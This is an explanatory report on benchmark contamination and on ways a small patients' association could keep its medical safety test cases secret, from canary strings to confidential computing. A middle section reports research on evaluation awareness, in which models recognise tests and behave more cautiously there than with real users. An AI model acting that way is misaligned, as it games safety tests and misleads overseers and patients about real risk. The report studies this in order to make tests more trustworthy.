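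Keeping test items secret blocks only some of these routes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) argues that a held-out set protects only against the items themselves reaching the training data. A model may still have read the documents behind an item, learned the outcome of an event it is asked to predict, or practised on many items of the same pattern. Reading the source documents is no problem for the association, because a chatbot that learned about ibuprofen and kidneys from a medical guideline has learned what patients need it to know. The paper counts prior access as contamination only when it lets a model reach the score without the ability the test is meant to measure.

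### What 80 leaked cases do to a score

Suppose 80 of the 400 cases have leaked, and a chatbot handles 60 percent of unseen cases and 95 percent of leaked ones well. It passes 192 of the 320 unseen cases and 76 of the 80 leaked ones, for a total of 268 out of 400, or 67 percent. The leak inflates its score by 7 percentage points, which is the share of cases that leaked (0.2) multiplied by the difference between the two pass rates (35 points). A safer chatbot that had seen none of the cases and handled 65 percent of them well would rank lower.

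The average also doesn't show which cases leaked. If 40 of the cases are about kidney disease and all 40 leaked, the chatbot passes 38 of them instead of 24. The association might then tell kidney patients that the problem was nearly solved.

If the association knew which cases had leaked, it could leave them out and recover the 60 percent score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a harsher correction that counts every leaked item as wrong. In the example, this gives 192 out of 400, or 48 percent. That is too low because the chatbot would have handled about 48 of the leaked cases well anyway.

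The correction moved Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from first to last among four public base models, which are models that their developers have not yet trained to hold conversations. Its average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6. The researchers gave each model questions from 20 benchmarks, let it keep writing after it had answered, and counted the other test items that it wrote out in full, with the answers. ERNIE reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, a public programming test from 2021, and 35 percent of the main set of GPQA, the science test whose users agree not to reveal its examples online. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent of HumanEval and nothing from GPQA.

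Finding a leaked item does not show how much the leak raised the score. Singh (2026) measured this in *LeakScale* by controlling which answers each model was trained on. Singh wrote 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one from the task. Each model had two versions, each trained on the answers to a different half of the tasks, so Singh could compare a version trained on the answer with one that was not, on the same task.

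Seeing the answer raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from about 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. These gains depend on how strongly Singh trained the models, so they cannot serve as a standard correction for other tests. The gain persisted after rewording, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, so the association could not make a leaked case safe to reuse by rephrasing it.

### Behaving well only on the test

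When a model memorises the answer to a maths problem, the only harm is a false score, because the model is no worse at maths than before. A leaked safety test can also mislead people about danger. The model may learn to answer carefully when it recognises a test item but keep giving users its old advice. In the example, 28 of the chatbot's 268 passes would be of this kind and would not make any patient safer.

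There is little direct evidence that leaked items have this effect on safety. The closest comes from *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested models that screen prompts for danger. It used 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. One model, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 57.2 points less accurate on the new prompts. Training on the public prompts could explain this gap, but the new prompts were also subtler and put the harmful request in a misleading context.

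Researchers have done much more work on whether models can tell a test from ordinary use, whether or not the items have leaked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six models with public parameters and found a signal in all six that separated benchmark questions from real users' messages. Given one of each, the signal correctly identified the benchmark question more than 70 percent of the time. But a judge found no sign of such awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's replies, so looking for remarks like "this seems to be a test" is a poor way to check whether a model recognizes one.

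*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gave four models harmful requests in English and five Indian languages, sometimes with a note saying that the conversation was a scored safety test. The note raised refusals by 10.6 points in English and by an average of 14.4 points in the Indian languages. Without the note, the models refused less often in the Indian languages than in English, and adding it removed that difference. A group of Tamil or Bengali speakers who ran an obvious safety test could therefore miss the gap they set out to measure. However, an explicit note is a much stronger signal of a test than a familiar test item, and the study covered only medium-sized models with reasoning mode switched off.

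Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour in ordinary testing. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that newer open models remark more often that they are being tested, and that this inflates their measured safety. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also found more refusals when models made such remarks, but describes the link as only a correlation. An alarming prompt might produce both the remark and the refusal. Garg and colleagues cite a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found a limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) tested 37 open models and found that its measures of awareness mostly did not rise and fall together, so a model that is good at spotting tests will not necessarily behave differently in them.

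Developers and evaluators have already withheld results because of this problem. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it did not report full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5. The model's outputs had often included statements that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour there to be representative. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model for the same reason. Affected communities may have an advantage in writing realistic tests, because people who have sent worried messages about their own kidneys know how such messages read.

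### Training on the cases or testing with them

Most benchmark owners don't want developers to train on their tests. An affected community may want developers to train on its test so that the harm stops, as some members did when the developer offered £40,000 for the cases. But once a model has been trained on a case, a good reply to that case no longer shows that the danger has gone.

The trust's terms could require splitting the data, which gives the association some of both. Suppose the association first sets aside all 60 of its cases about liver disease. It then draws 100 of the other 340 at random, gives those to the developer for training, and keeps the remaining 240. The table shows one possible outcome.

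| Part of the data | Passed before training | Passed after training | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 released cases | 60% | 95% | The model has learned these cases |
| 240 held-out cases on the same dangers | 60% | 78% | Much of the improvement extends to cases the developer never saw |
| 60 held-out cases on liver disease | 60% | 63% | No clear improvement on dangers the developer was not shown |

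The second row is the one to publish. It shows that the rate of bad advice on the dangers covered has fallen from 40 to 22 percent, give or take about 5 points. We can learn almost nothing about other patients from the 95 percent in the first row, although a low score there would have meant that the training had failed even on its own examples. The liver result is also plausible, since PsychoSafe reports that its training helped only in the area it covered.

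The comparison works only if the released and held-out cases are alike, so the draw has to be random. Different versions of the same case must also go in the same set. If a volunteer wrote five variants of the ibuprofen question and the developer received two, the other three would no longer count as unseen.

Splitting its cases makes a small group's test less precise. People with a rare disease might have only 40 cases, and if they held back 30, the margin of error would be about 15 points. They might do better to describe the dangers to developers in plain words and keep all the cases for testing. That would also fit the evaluation-only term.

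Holding cases back can also hurt people. If the only case about taking ibuprofen with lithium is in the held-out part, the developer may never learn that its chatbot gets this wrong. When a held-out case reveals a danger that could kill someone, the steward should tell the developer about it and move the case to the released part, since losing one test item does little harm.

### Canary strings and other traces

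A canary string is a long random code that the owner puts in every test file. An honest developer can search its training data for the code and delete any document that contains it. Anyone can also prompt the finished model to see whether it produces the code, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, has such a code in each of its tasks.

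*Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the method does nothing against a developer that wants the test data in order to raise its score. People can also copy a question into a forum without the code, and nobody includes it when they type a case into a chatbot.

If a model produces the code, it was almost certainly trained on a document that contained it. That document may not have been the test, since people also quote canary strings in articles about contamination. Failure to produce the code proves very little, because the code may have appeared too few times in the training data for the model to memorise it, or the developer may have deleted the code and kept the questions.

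*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, puts the same canary code in its public repository and in every item of a private set. If a model produces the code and its developer never had access to the repository, the private set must have leaked. However, few developers could show that they had never collected a public web page. Separate codes would work better. The association could put one code in the released cases, another in the university's copy and a third in the regulator's. If a model produced the second code, the university's copy would be the likely source of the leak, but this would not show who was to blame or that any developer had used the copy deliberately.

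Another approach hides the marker in the wording. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) rewrites test questions so that their wording follows a secret statistical pattern. The researchers then trained small models on the rewritten questions and looked for traces of the pattern in the models' predictions. A watermark is harder to remove than a code, but the owner has to add it before releasing any questions. Communities may also dislike having software reword what they wrote, especially if they chose the words because patients use them.

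Models sometimes reveal a leak without a marker, as ERNIE did by reciting whole questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions for a task that involved harmonising a tune for four voices. The model listed the four vocal ranges that the marking program checked, although the instructions had not mentioned them. Vocal ranges are partly textbook knowledge, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But in normal use the model stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on one.

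If a model reproduces a long test question and its answer word for word, that is strong evidence that both were in its training data. ERNIE even reproduced a spelling mistake from the original HumanEval file. Researchers found this by letting base models generate text without stopping, which developers of closed chatbots seldom allow.

### How reliable is statistical detection?

When a model does not reproduce any of a test's text, researchers look for weaker evidence that it was trained on the test. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text it was trained on. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* describes a detection method that uses the order of the test items. If a model assigns a higher probability to a test file in its published order than in a shuffled one, it was probably trained on that file.

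Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, compared three leading methods on 25 models:

- **LLM Dataset Inference** compares the suspect data with similar data that the model has certainly not seen. It combines many weak signs of familiarity and calculates how likely the difference would be by chance.
- **Post-Hoc Dataset Inference** is for cases where no such unseen data exists. It trains a small model to write artificial text in the same style and uses that for comparison.
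- **CoDeC** shows the model another item from the same dataset first. This usually helps a model predict new material, so if it often makes the predictions worse, the model has probably seen the dataset before.

Most of the tests used models with public training records, so the researchers could check the methods' verdicts. Only 201 of 335 verdicts (60 percent) were right.

The methods failed in different ways. In the first trial, each method classified samples of about 2,000 documents, half from data the models had trained on and half from data they had not. LLM Dataset Inference was right 28 times out of 32. CoDeC labeled every sample as training data, so it was right half the time. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference was right only 12 times, because 2,000 documents were too few for it to learn to generate convincing artificial text. With far more data, it was right 23 times.

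LLM Dataset Inference did worse on real benchmarks. It wrongly flagged OLMo 2, an open model, as having trained on the training sections of two benchmarks that its developers had not used. The researchers suspect that the comparison data differed in style or difficulty, and that the method treated the difference as a sign of training. It also failed to detect that all seven medical models tested had trained on the training questions from one medical exam. On Polish models, both methods the researchers tried were less reliable on small datasets. The researchers used standard settings throughout, so careful tuning might improve the results.

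The patients' association would struggle to use any of these methods. LLM Dataset Inference, the best of the three in the first trial, used at least 1,000 texts for its final comparison, and the association has only 400 cases. A larger community collection could benefit from the method, because splitting the collection at random supplies the unseen data of the same kind that the method most needs. All the methods also need the probabilities that a model assigns to words, which companies often do not give to outsiders.

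Even a method that worked as designed would give false alarms. Zarzecki and colleagues counted a result as positive if chance would produce it less than one time in ten. If an association checked ten models that had not trained on its test, it could therefore expect one false positive. A positive result justifies asking the developer whether it trained on the test, but not accusing it of cheating.

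In October 2026, Yang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about tests of AI agents. They examined nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on several benchmarks. For each, they asked whether the test could have entered the training data, whether the agent could have looked up the answers, and whether the testing software had revealed answers. They could not rule out any of the three for any set-up. They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all caused by the testing software.

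The auditors could not establish whether any model had trained on the tests. Eight of the nine benchmarks had public tasks and answers, but the auditors did not know whether the models' training had ended before or after these appeared. They also compared 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks with similar tasks from the same software projects. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 identified a file that needed changing in 71 percent of the benchmark tasks and 61 percent of the others. This 10-point gap could be a sign of training on the tests, but it could also be chance, because the margin of error ran from 3 points in favor of the other tasks to 23 points in favor of the benchmark tasks. The benchmark tasks may also be easier to follow, because people had selected them for clarity.

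### Records of training data

Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that open records of a model's training data are the most reliable basis for judging whether a benchmark is clean, and that statistical tests can only supplement them. The other evidence supports this. A record can show that a particular file went into a particular model on a particular date, whereas with a statistical test this has to be inferred from the model's behaviour. Records are not complete proof either, because a search for the exact text will miss paraphrases, and Singh's work shows that knowing a model saw an item is not enough to determine how much its score rose.

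Developers currently disclose very little of this. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers review developers' system cards (the reports published with new models), benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. Of the 38 documents analysed, 5 percent fully reported what had been done to keep test items out of training, and 21 percent mentioned it at all. None covered all five of the researchers' types of contamination. System cards disclosed the least. The percentages are rough because the readers often disagreed about how to classify a document. The analysis also covered only one result per document, the first score for a model's abilities, and a developer might say more about its safety tests elsewhere.

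The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The summary can name the main sources, but it is unlikely to show whether the data included a file of 400 medical cases. The association would need to ask more specific questions, such as whether the developer had searched for the association's canary string, in which data and on what date. Angulo and colleagues propose a disclosure form that accepts "unknown" as an answer if the developer explains why. This would at least show which developers had checked but could not tell, and which had never checked.

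A developer can search for a canary string without seeing any of the cases. To search for the cases themselves, it would normally need a copy of them, which the association is trying to avoid. The association could instead send digital fingerprints, short codes calculated from the text of each case. But an ordinary fingerprint matches only an exact copy, so changing a single word in the ibuprofen case would hide it.

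## How can a model be tested without revealing the test?

Leaks are so hard to detect that a steward does better to prevent them. This is difficult because a model must receive a question to answer it, and whoever runs the model can normally read what it receives. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) proposed "private benchmarking", which produces a score while keeping the test hidden from the model's developer. The paper sorted the ways of doing this by whom the two sides have to trust.

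### Gated downloads and encrypted answers

Gated access protects a test least, because everyone granted access gets a readable copy. The steward has to trust all of them and anyone they share the file with. Gating does keep out web crawlers that collect training data, and it gives the steward a list of who received the test if a copy turns up elsewhere.

QuArch, a set of 2,671 questions about computer architecture, adds encryption. Its testing software stores the solutions in encrypted files and decrypts them only in the computer's memory (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *QUARCH*). This prevents accidental leaks, such as when a researcher uploads a folder that contains the answers. But the software needs the key to decrypt the solutions, so a determined user could probably read them. The model that grades the replies also receives the solutions, so users must run it on their own machines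 or use a service that guarantees not to train on the data it is sent.

Neither measure protects questions that were already public. Some of QuArch's questions came from exams on open university web pages, where a developer's software could have collected them years earlier. The website for new questions lets contributors try a draft on four language models, which sends the draft to those models. Prakash and colleagues therefore also keep a held-out set of questions. A model must be tested on this set to appear on the leaderboard, which should expose scores inflated by a leak.

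### Hidden test servers

A hidden test server keeps the answers on a computer that the steward controls. Participants usually download the questions, run their own models and upload the replies, and the server returns a score. This method suits questions whose answers are hard to work out. It would give the patients' association little protection, because any doctor who read the ibuprofen case could write the answer.

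Scores can also reveal answers. If a server marks 400 multiple-choice questions and reports the exact total, a developer can change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises. The steward can make this harder by limiting submissions and rounding the scores.

A stronger version hides the questions as well. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (Thomas, Shum and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned server for DGEval, a test of 1,678 questions about shipping dangerous goods. Users will sign a licence and receive scores without seeing the questions or answers. The server would have to send the questions to the model, and if the model runs on a company's computers, the company receives them. DGEval's 520 multiple-choice questions also appear word for word in an online training course, so any trainee could copy them.

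### Promises from the model's provider

The most widely used chatbots run only on computers that their developers or cloud partners control, so a steward that tests one has to rely on a promise about what happens to the test cases. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey of published research which estimated that researchers had leaked 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks to two early OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers had used forms of access that did not rule out training on the items.

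The steward should ask the company for two separate promises. Under a no-training promise, the company will not use the cases to change a model, but it may keep them in its logs for a while to look for misuse. Cases about overdoses or suicide are among the most likely to attract a reviewer's attention. Under a no-retention promise, the company deletes the prompts and replies as soon as it has answered. The steward can't check whether the company kept either promise, and a small charity may find it hard to get a no-retention promise.

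Testing is cheap. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models on medical physics calculations, and a full run of 1,200 questions cost between $0.30 and $22.47. At the same prices per question, the association's 400 cases would cost between $0.10 and $7.50, plus the cost of grading.

The company that provides the grading model has to make the same promises. Thomas and colleagues used a Google model to grade the replies to 360 open-ended questions, so Google presumably received the reference answers as well as the questions. Another Google model scored highest on the same test. The grading could not have helped that model in that round, but it could help a later one if Google kept the data and trained on it.

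### Testing on the steward's own computers

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A steward can download such a model and run it offline, so the developer never receives the test cases. Everyone else then has to trust the steward to run the test properly.

Thomas and colleagues ran open models with up to 70 billion parameters on a machine with two 96-gigabyte graphics processors. A machine like that probably costs $20,000 or more. A good laptop can run the smallest models, and a steward willing to trust a cloud company can rent larger machines by the hour.

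The main drawback is that these may not be the models people use. The best open model in the DGEval study answered 66 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 96 percent for the best commercial one. Stronger open models exist, but many are too large for this kind of machine. A patients' association that tested only models it could run itself would learn little about the chatbots on most members' phones.

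For closed models, the developer could give the model and the steward could give the test data to a third party that runs the test. The developer would then have to trust the third party with a model that may have cost billions of dollars to build. A government institute might be able to arrange this, but a patients' association almost certainly could not.

### Hiding the test and the model from each other

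Confidential computing replaces the trusted third party with a special processor. It keeps a program and its data encrypted in a protected area that even the computer's owner should be unable to read. A test of a closed chatbot would go like this:

1. The association and the developer agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score.
2. The processor loads the program and issues a signed statement showing exactly which program it has loaded.
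3. Both sides check the statement. The association then encrypts its cases, and the developer its model, so that only the protected area can decrypt them.
4. The program runs the test inside the protected area and sends out the score.

Rajore and colleagues found that this protection slows testing very little. Llama 2 7B, a small language model from 2023, took 0.0530 seconds per item on an ordinary graphics processor and 0.0535 seconds with the protection switched on.

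Both sides still have to trust the chip maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from several makers' protected processors by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the server's memory. The program can also reveal the test if it sends the chatbot's replies to the developer, because a reply such as "with your kidney disease, avoid ibuprofen" reveals most of the case. But if it releases only the score, the developer doesn't learn what to fix, and the association can't read the dangerous advice it wants to warn patients about.

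Secure multi-party computation relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. Each side splits each of its numbers into two random-looking parts and gives one part to the other side. To add a secret 7 and a secret 5, for example, they split 7 into 52 and −45, and 5 into 18 and −13. One side adds 52 and 18 to get 70, the other adds −45 and −13 to get −58, and the two results add up to 12. The part each side receives doesn't reveal the other's number. Multiplication requires the two sides to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every word.

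With this method, Llama 2 7B took 12.3 seconds per item, about 230 times as long as normal. The two computers exchanged roughly 199,000 gigabytes to process 5,153 items. At that rate, the association's 400 cases would need about 15,400 gigabytes, which would take two weeks to transfer over a 100-megabit office connection. Full chatbot replies would take much longer, because the timings used short passages of 100 tokens (words or parts of words). The developer also has to reveal the model's design, though not its weights, and the fastest versions assume that both sides follow the instructions.

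Neither technique shows that the developer supplied the same model it offers to the public. The association would need other evidence, such as a comparison of the two models' replies to harmless questions.

Rajore and colleagues released their software for free, and Microsoft, Google and Amazon all rent out computers for confidential computing. But three benchmarks from 2026, QuArch, DGEval and MedPhysBench, describe simpler protections.

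### Committing to a test in advance

When a steward keeps a test secret, outsiders may suspect it of changing the questions after seeing the results. A cryptographic commitment deals with this suspicion without revealing anything early:

1. The association puts its 400 cases, with their answers and rubrics, into one file and stops editing it.
2. It adds a long random number to the file.
3. It runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which calculates a 64-character fingerprint, and publishes that code with the date. Any edit to the file would change the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file.
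4. When it retires the test, it publishes the file and the random number. Anyone can then recalculate the code and check that it matches.

The random number prevents people from guessing the prompt. If the association had committed to a single short prompt like "a photo of a guide cane" without the number, someone could hash thousands of likely prompts until one matched. With the number added, they would have to guess the number as well.

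A match proves that the association had this exact file when it published the code. It doesn't prove that the answers are right, that the file never leaked, or that the association used it in the test. The association could also publish codes for five different files and later reveal only the most convenient one, so it should publish a single code where people would notice any others.

Rajore and colleagues suggest making a separate commitment for each item, so that an auditor can open 100 chosen at random without seeing the rest. If fewer than 95 percent of all the items were sound, the chance of all 100 passing would be at most 0.6 percent. For the association, this would mean showing the auditor a quarter of its cases. To prove that the developer's model was tested on the same cases, the steward also needs either a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing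 the data behind it, or a protected processor that checks the commitment before running the test.

MedPhysBench shows why a commitment does not guarantee quality. Nusrat published one hash that fixes the inputs of all 1,200 test questions, and others for the software that words and grades them. After testing the models, Nusrat read the official report on radiation shielding that some of the questions relied on, and found that they had misstated one point and left another open. The software had marked nine of the four best models' answers wrong, but four of those nine followed the report. Nusrat kept the original grading, disclosed the problem and reported its effect on the scores, which is more useful to readers than quietly correcting the test.

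### Can software replace a leaked test?

MedPhysBench can produce a new test at almost no cost. Ten programs choose the numbers for each question, such as the size of a radiation beam, and calculate the answer. A secret key determines which numbers they choose. Anyone can read the programs, but predicting the questions requires the key. If the questions leak, Nusrat can change the key and generate another 1,200.

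Musawi and Lu (2025) propose in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* that new test items should take little effort to create, measure the same abilities as the old ones and be equally hard, and that having seen old items should give no advantage. Their example is the Caesar cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet.

Even this test did not fully remove the effect of familiarity. GPT-4o, tested in late 2024, got 82 percent of English texts right with a shift of three letters but only 40 percent with a shift of six. Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to training data, because a shift of three is the most common version online.

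MedPhysBench has a similar weakness in the questions that ask a model to check a colleague's worksheet. Worksheets with a planted mistake were often shorter than correct ones, and Nusrat calculated that a rule based only on length would catch 38 percent of them. A model trained on the public programs could learn this pattern, and changing the key would not help.

Only some parts of a case drawn from lived experience can be varied automatically. A program could replace ibuprofen with naproxen, or kidney disease with heart failure, but a doctor would have to check each combination because the right answer might change. The patient's own wording is harder to generate. Someone might write that their blood tests "came back a bit off" and never mention their kidneys, in which case the test is whether the chatbot asks. A template would lose this kind of detail. Singh's experiment showed that rewording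 the old case would not be enough either.

Speech is harder still. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, points out that a recording fuses the words with the speaker's accent, emotion and identity. Testers can't change one of these as easily as they can swap a word in a written sentence. The survey also notes that some systems cut off people who pause mid-sentence for cognitive reasons, as if they had finished. A group testing for this would probably need new recordings of people who speak that way.

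The association could instead replace its test cases by hand. If writing and checking a case took two hours, replacing 100 cases a year would take 200 hours, or ten hours for each of the twenty volunteers. That is a lot of unpaid work, but the test would then cover new drugs and new ways of asking about them.

### A sealed examination

*LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) proposes keeping a test secret only until the models have taken it. The organisers publish the rules in advance, but not the questions or even the types of task. They invite outsiders to submit tasks, seal the chosen ones in an encrypted archive and publish its hash. Developers then commit to one version of their model. The organisers run every model with the same software, then publish the tasks, the scoring code and the results.

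This removes much of the worry about sending questions to a closed model. The company still sees them, but by then it has promised not to change the model, and the questions will soon be public anyway. Cruz and Aji also want to stop developers from trying many versions and reporting only the best. They cite research on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, where developers privately tested as many as 27 variants before releasing one.

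Cruz and Aji have not yet tried the exam they propose, so the evidence supports the need for such an exam more than it supports their design. They cite a study in which some models' accuracy fell by up to 13 percent on new school maths problems modelled on a well-known public set. Their suggested pilot would have five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 items each, and their timetable adds up to roughly four or five months.

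They acknowledge several weaknesses. A company could secretly change a closed model during the exam or pass the questions to another system, so they would report results for closed models separately, as less certain. The organisers would need rules on conflicts of interest and a procedure for correcting mistakes. A handful of tasks might also favour some models by chance.

A patients' association would benefit from having someone else run the exam. But the cases in each exam can't be reused, and the result applies only to the model version tested, which the developer may replace within months. Cruz and Aji also advise organisers to avoid tasks that need personal data or sensitive content, which could exclude many cases based on members' own illnesses.

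### Publishing a test that models cannot learn from

Al-Lawati and colleagues want to publish tests in a form that a model can answer but not be trained on. When a model processes a question, it converts each token into lists of numbers, layer by layer. It stores some of these in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to process the whole question again for every word of its reply. Al-Lawati and colleagues would publish this cache in place of the question, along with one more list of numbers from the model's second-to-last layer. A model could use these to write an answer. It could not be trained on the question in the usual way, because that means learning to predict each word from the ones before it, and the published data doesn't include the question's words.

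Different models use different internal numbers, so a cache made with one model, the "anchor", must be translated before another model can use it. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one neural network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. The proposal is based on related results like this one, not on a trial of the whole scheme.

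The most serious objection is that people may be able to recover the questions, since researchers have already reconstructed text from caches. Al-Lawati and colleagues reply that these attacks work much less well on the designs that many current models use, and that adding noise can help. But anyone who can run the anchor model may have a simpler option, which is to load the cache and ask the model to repeat the question. A model that can answer a question can probably restate it. For sensitive data, Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest keeping the anchor model's weights private, but then everyone has to trust whoever holds them.

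The scheme also suits safety tests poorly because it would publish the answers as ordinary text. Unlike the answer "42" to a maths problem, a rubric that says "warns her that ibuprofen can damage her kidneys" reveals most of the case. The scheme also works poorly for conversations with several turns, which rules out tests like SAFE-Teen. Translation errors could build up over a long reply, and a reviewer could not read the questions. Storage is a smaller problem because compression could reduce the cache for 100,000 tokens with Llama 2 7B from 50 gigabytes to about 350 megabytes.

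### What could a small association run?

The table gives rough estimates for the association's 400 cases.

| Technique | Who else can read the cases | Money and skill | Could the association do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated download | Every approved user | Free; a few hours to set up, then time to check applicants | Yes |
| Encrypted answers | Approved users see the questions, and determined ones the answers | A day or two of a programmer's time | With a volunteer who can program |
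| Hidden test server | Participants or model providers see the questions | Several weeks of programming, then regular maintenance | Probably not |
| No-retention agreement | The provider, while it answers | A few dollars a run, and the provider's consent | It could run the test but might not get the agreement |
| Own computer | Nobody | From nothing to over $20,000; moderate technical skill | Yes, for smaller open models |
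| Confidential computing | Nobody, if the processor is secure | Rented hardware, weeks of a specialist's time and the developer's cooperation | No |
| Multi-party computation | Nobody, if both sides follow the protocol | Cryptographers, a very fast connection and the developer's cooperation | No |
| Commitment | Nobody | Free; about an hour | Yes |

Without outside help, the association could keep the cases on its own computer, publish a commitment and test small open models there. For closed chatbots, it could draw 50 cases at random, send them under a no-training promise and then treat them as used. Its 400 cases would last eight rounds. Each score would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 5 if it sent all 400 at once, so from a single round the association could identify a chatbot that was often dangerous but could not detect a modest improvement.

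## What can outsiders check when a test is kept closed?

Suppose the patients' association tests a chatbot on 50 of its secret cases and announces that the chatbot gave dangerous advice in 20 of them. The company answers that its own tests found no such problem. A journalist trying to find out who is right can't read the cases, because sharing them would spoil the test. The journalist could still find out quite a lot, depending on which doubt they want to settle.

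### Repeating, validating and auditing

A result is repeatable if running the same cases on the same model again gives about the same score. Outsiders can check this without reading the cases if somebody runs the cases for them and they know the model version, the instructions it received and how the association marked the replies. Repeating a test can expose a careless error or an invented number, but not a bad test, because a wrong reference answer produces the same wrong score every time.

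A test is valid if it measures what its owner claims. To check this, someone who knows the subject has to read the cases, rubrics and replies together. A doctor might notice that a rubric follows withdrawn guidance, and a patient might notice that nobody would phrase a question the way the test does.

An audit examines the people and organisations behind the score. An auditor would ask the chatbot's developer what it trained the model on, and whether it supplied the same model that the public uses. The auditor would ask the association who paid for the test, who has had a copy, and whether it ran other tests without reporting them. Little of this evidence is in the test file. Even if Epoch AI had published every FrontierMath problem, readers could not have told from the problems that OpenAI was paying for them.

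| Check | What the outsider needs | Possible while the cases stay secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the score | Someone to run the cases, the model version and the settings | Yes, if the owner runs them on request |
| Check validity | The cases, rubrics and replies, and knowledge of the subject | Only for people whom the owner lets in |
| Audit the model's developer | Training records and the model itself | Yes, because the developer holds this evidence |
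| Audit the test's owner | Contracts, accounts, and a log of every run and every copy | Mostly |

### The case for open tests

Weval, a free platform from the Collective Intelligence Project, lets anyone do the first two checks on the tests in its public library. An expert describes a situation and lists what a good reply must contain, and the platform runs the test on popular models. The project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* gives a hypothetical example of a doctor in Mumbai whose patient has joint pain, fatigue and slight hair loss. A chatbot suggests malnutrition and infections linked to poor sanitation, although the patient is well nourished and an autoimmune disease would be a more usual explanation. The doctor could turn this consultation into a test. A company could easily dismiss one such test as an oddity, but hundreds from different countries might show a pattern.

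Weval welcomes contributions from everyone, especially domain experts who are not programmers. Contributors can write a test in an online editor, try it on live models for free and then propose it for the public library. The platform's software has the permissive MIT licence, so anyone may run their own copy, publicly or privately. A private copy keeps a test out of the library, but the companies whose models are tested still receive the prompts, as they do when someone tries a draft in the public editor.

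Openness matters most when the people who disagree about a result also distrust each other. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a test of political bias for which about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives produced 400 prompts and 107 criteria, with over 70 percent agreement across the political groups on what counts as bias. If the organisers had kept the prompts secret, a party whose supporters disliked the scores would have had an easy reason to reject them. In another project, Sri Lankan civil society groups tested chatbots on practical questions before the 2025 local elections, and most of the models gave generic and irrelevant answers. If voters can see such answers, they can judge them for themselves.

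The owner's independence also matters less when a test is open. The Collective Intelligence Project lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral AI among its partners, so a sceptic could reasonably wonder whether it judges them strictly enough. With an open test, the sceptic can run the same prompts and read the replies, and others can reuse the work. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, argues that private methods, code and data make an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise or build on.

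Developers can train on everything in the library, and the Collective Intelligence Project partly wants them to. It plans a set of tests for truthfulness and impartiality that developers could optimise for directly during training. That may well improve the models, but it would also make the public scores poor evidence of how the models behave on unpublished questions, so someone would still need to keep other test cases private.

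### Repeating a result without the questions

Two people who run the same test can get different scores without either making a mistake. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reports that different testing software produces different scores, and that evaluators scatter their results across incompatible formats. In joint tests with other governments' institutes, the UK AISI also found that small changes in method had a large effect on the outcome. In the ibuprofen case, a tester who told the chatbot to answer in one sentence might get the dose without the warning about kidneys. The chatbot would then fail partly because of the tester's instruction.

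On 22 September 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented joint work on this problem by AISI and the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from several institutions. In February, the coalition had launched Every Eval Ever, a shared format for recording results and a public database to hold them. The database accepts results produced with Inspect, the free testing software AISI had already released. According to the coalition, both developers and outside evaluators can submit results.

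Records of test results do not have to contain any test questions. One entry in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows that a third party, Arcadia Impact, ran GAIA on the model Grok 2 using version 0.3.87 of Inspect. It also gives the measure (accuracy), its scale from 0 to 1, and the score, about 0.038. One right answer out of 26 would give that score, and the hardest of the three levels in GAIA's public question set has 26 questions, so the score may cover only that level. If so, comparing it with a score for the whole test would be misleading. A useful record therefore also needs to identify the set of questions used.

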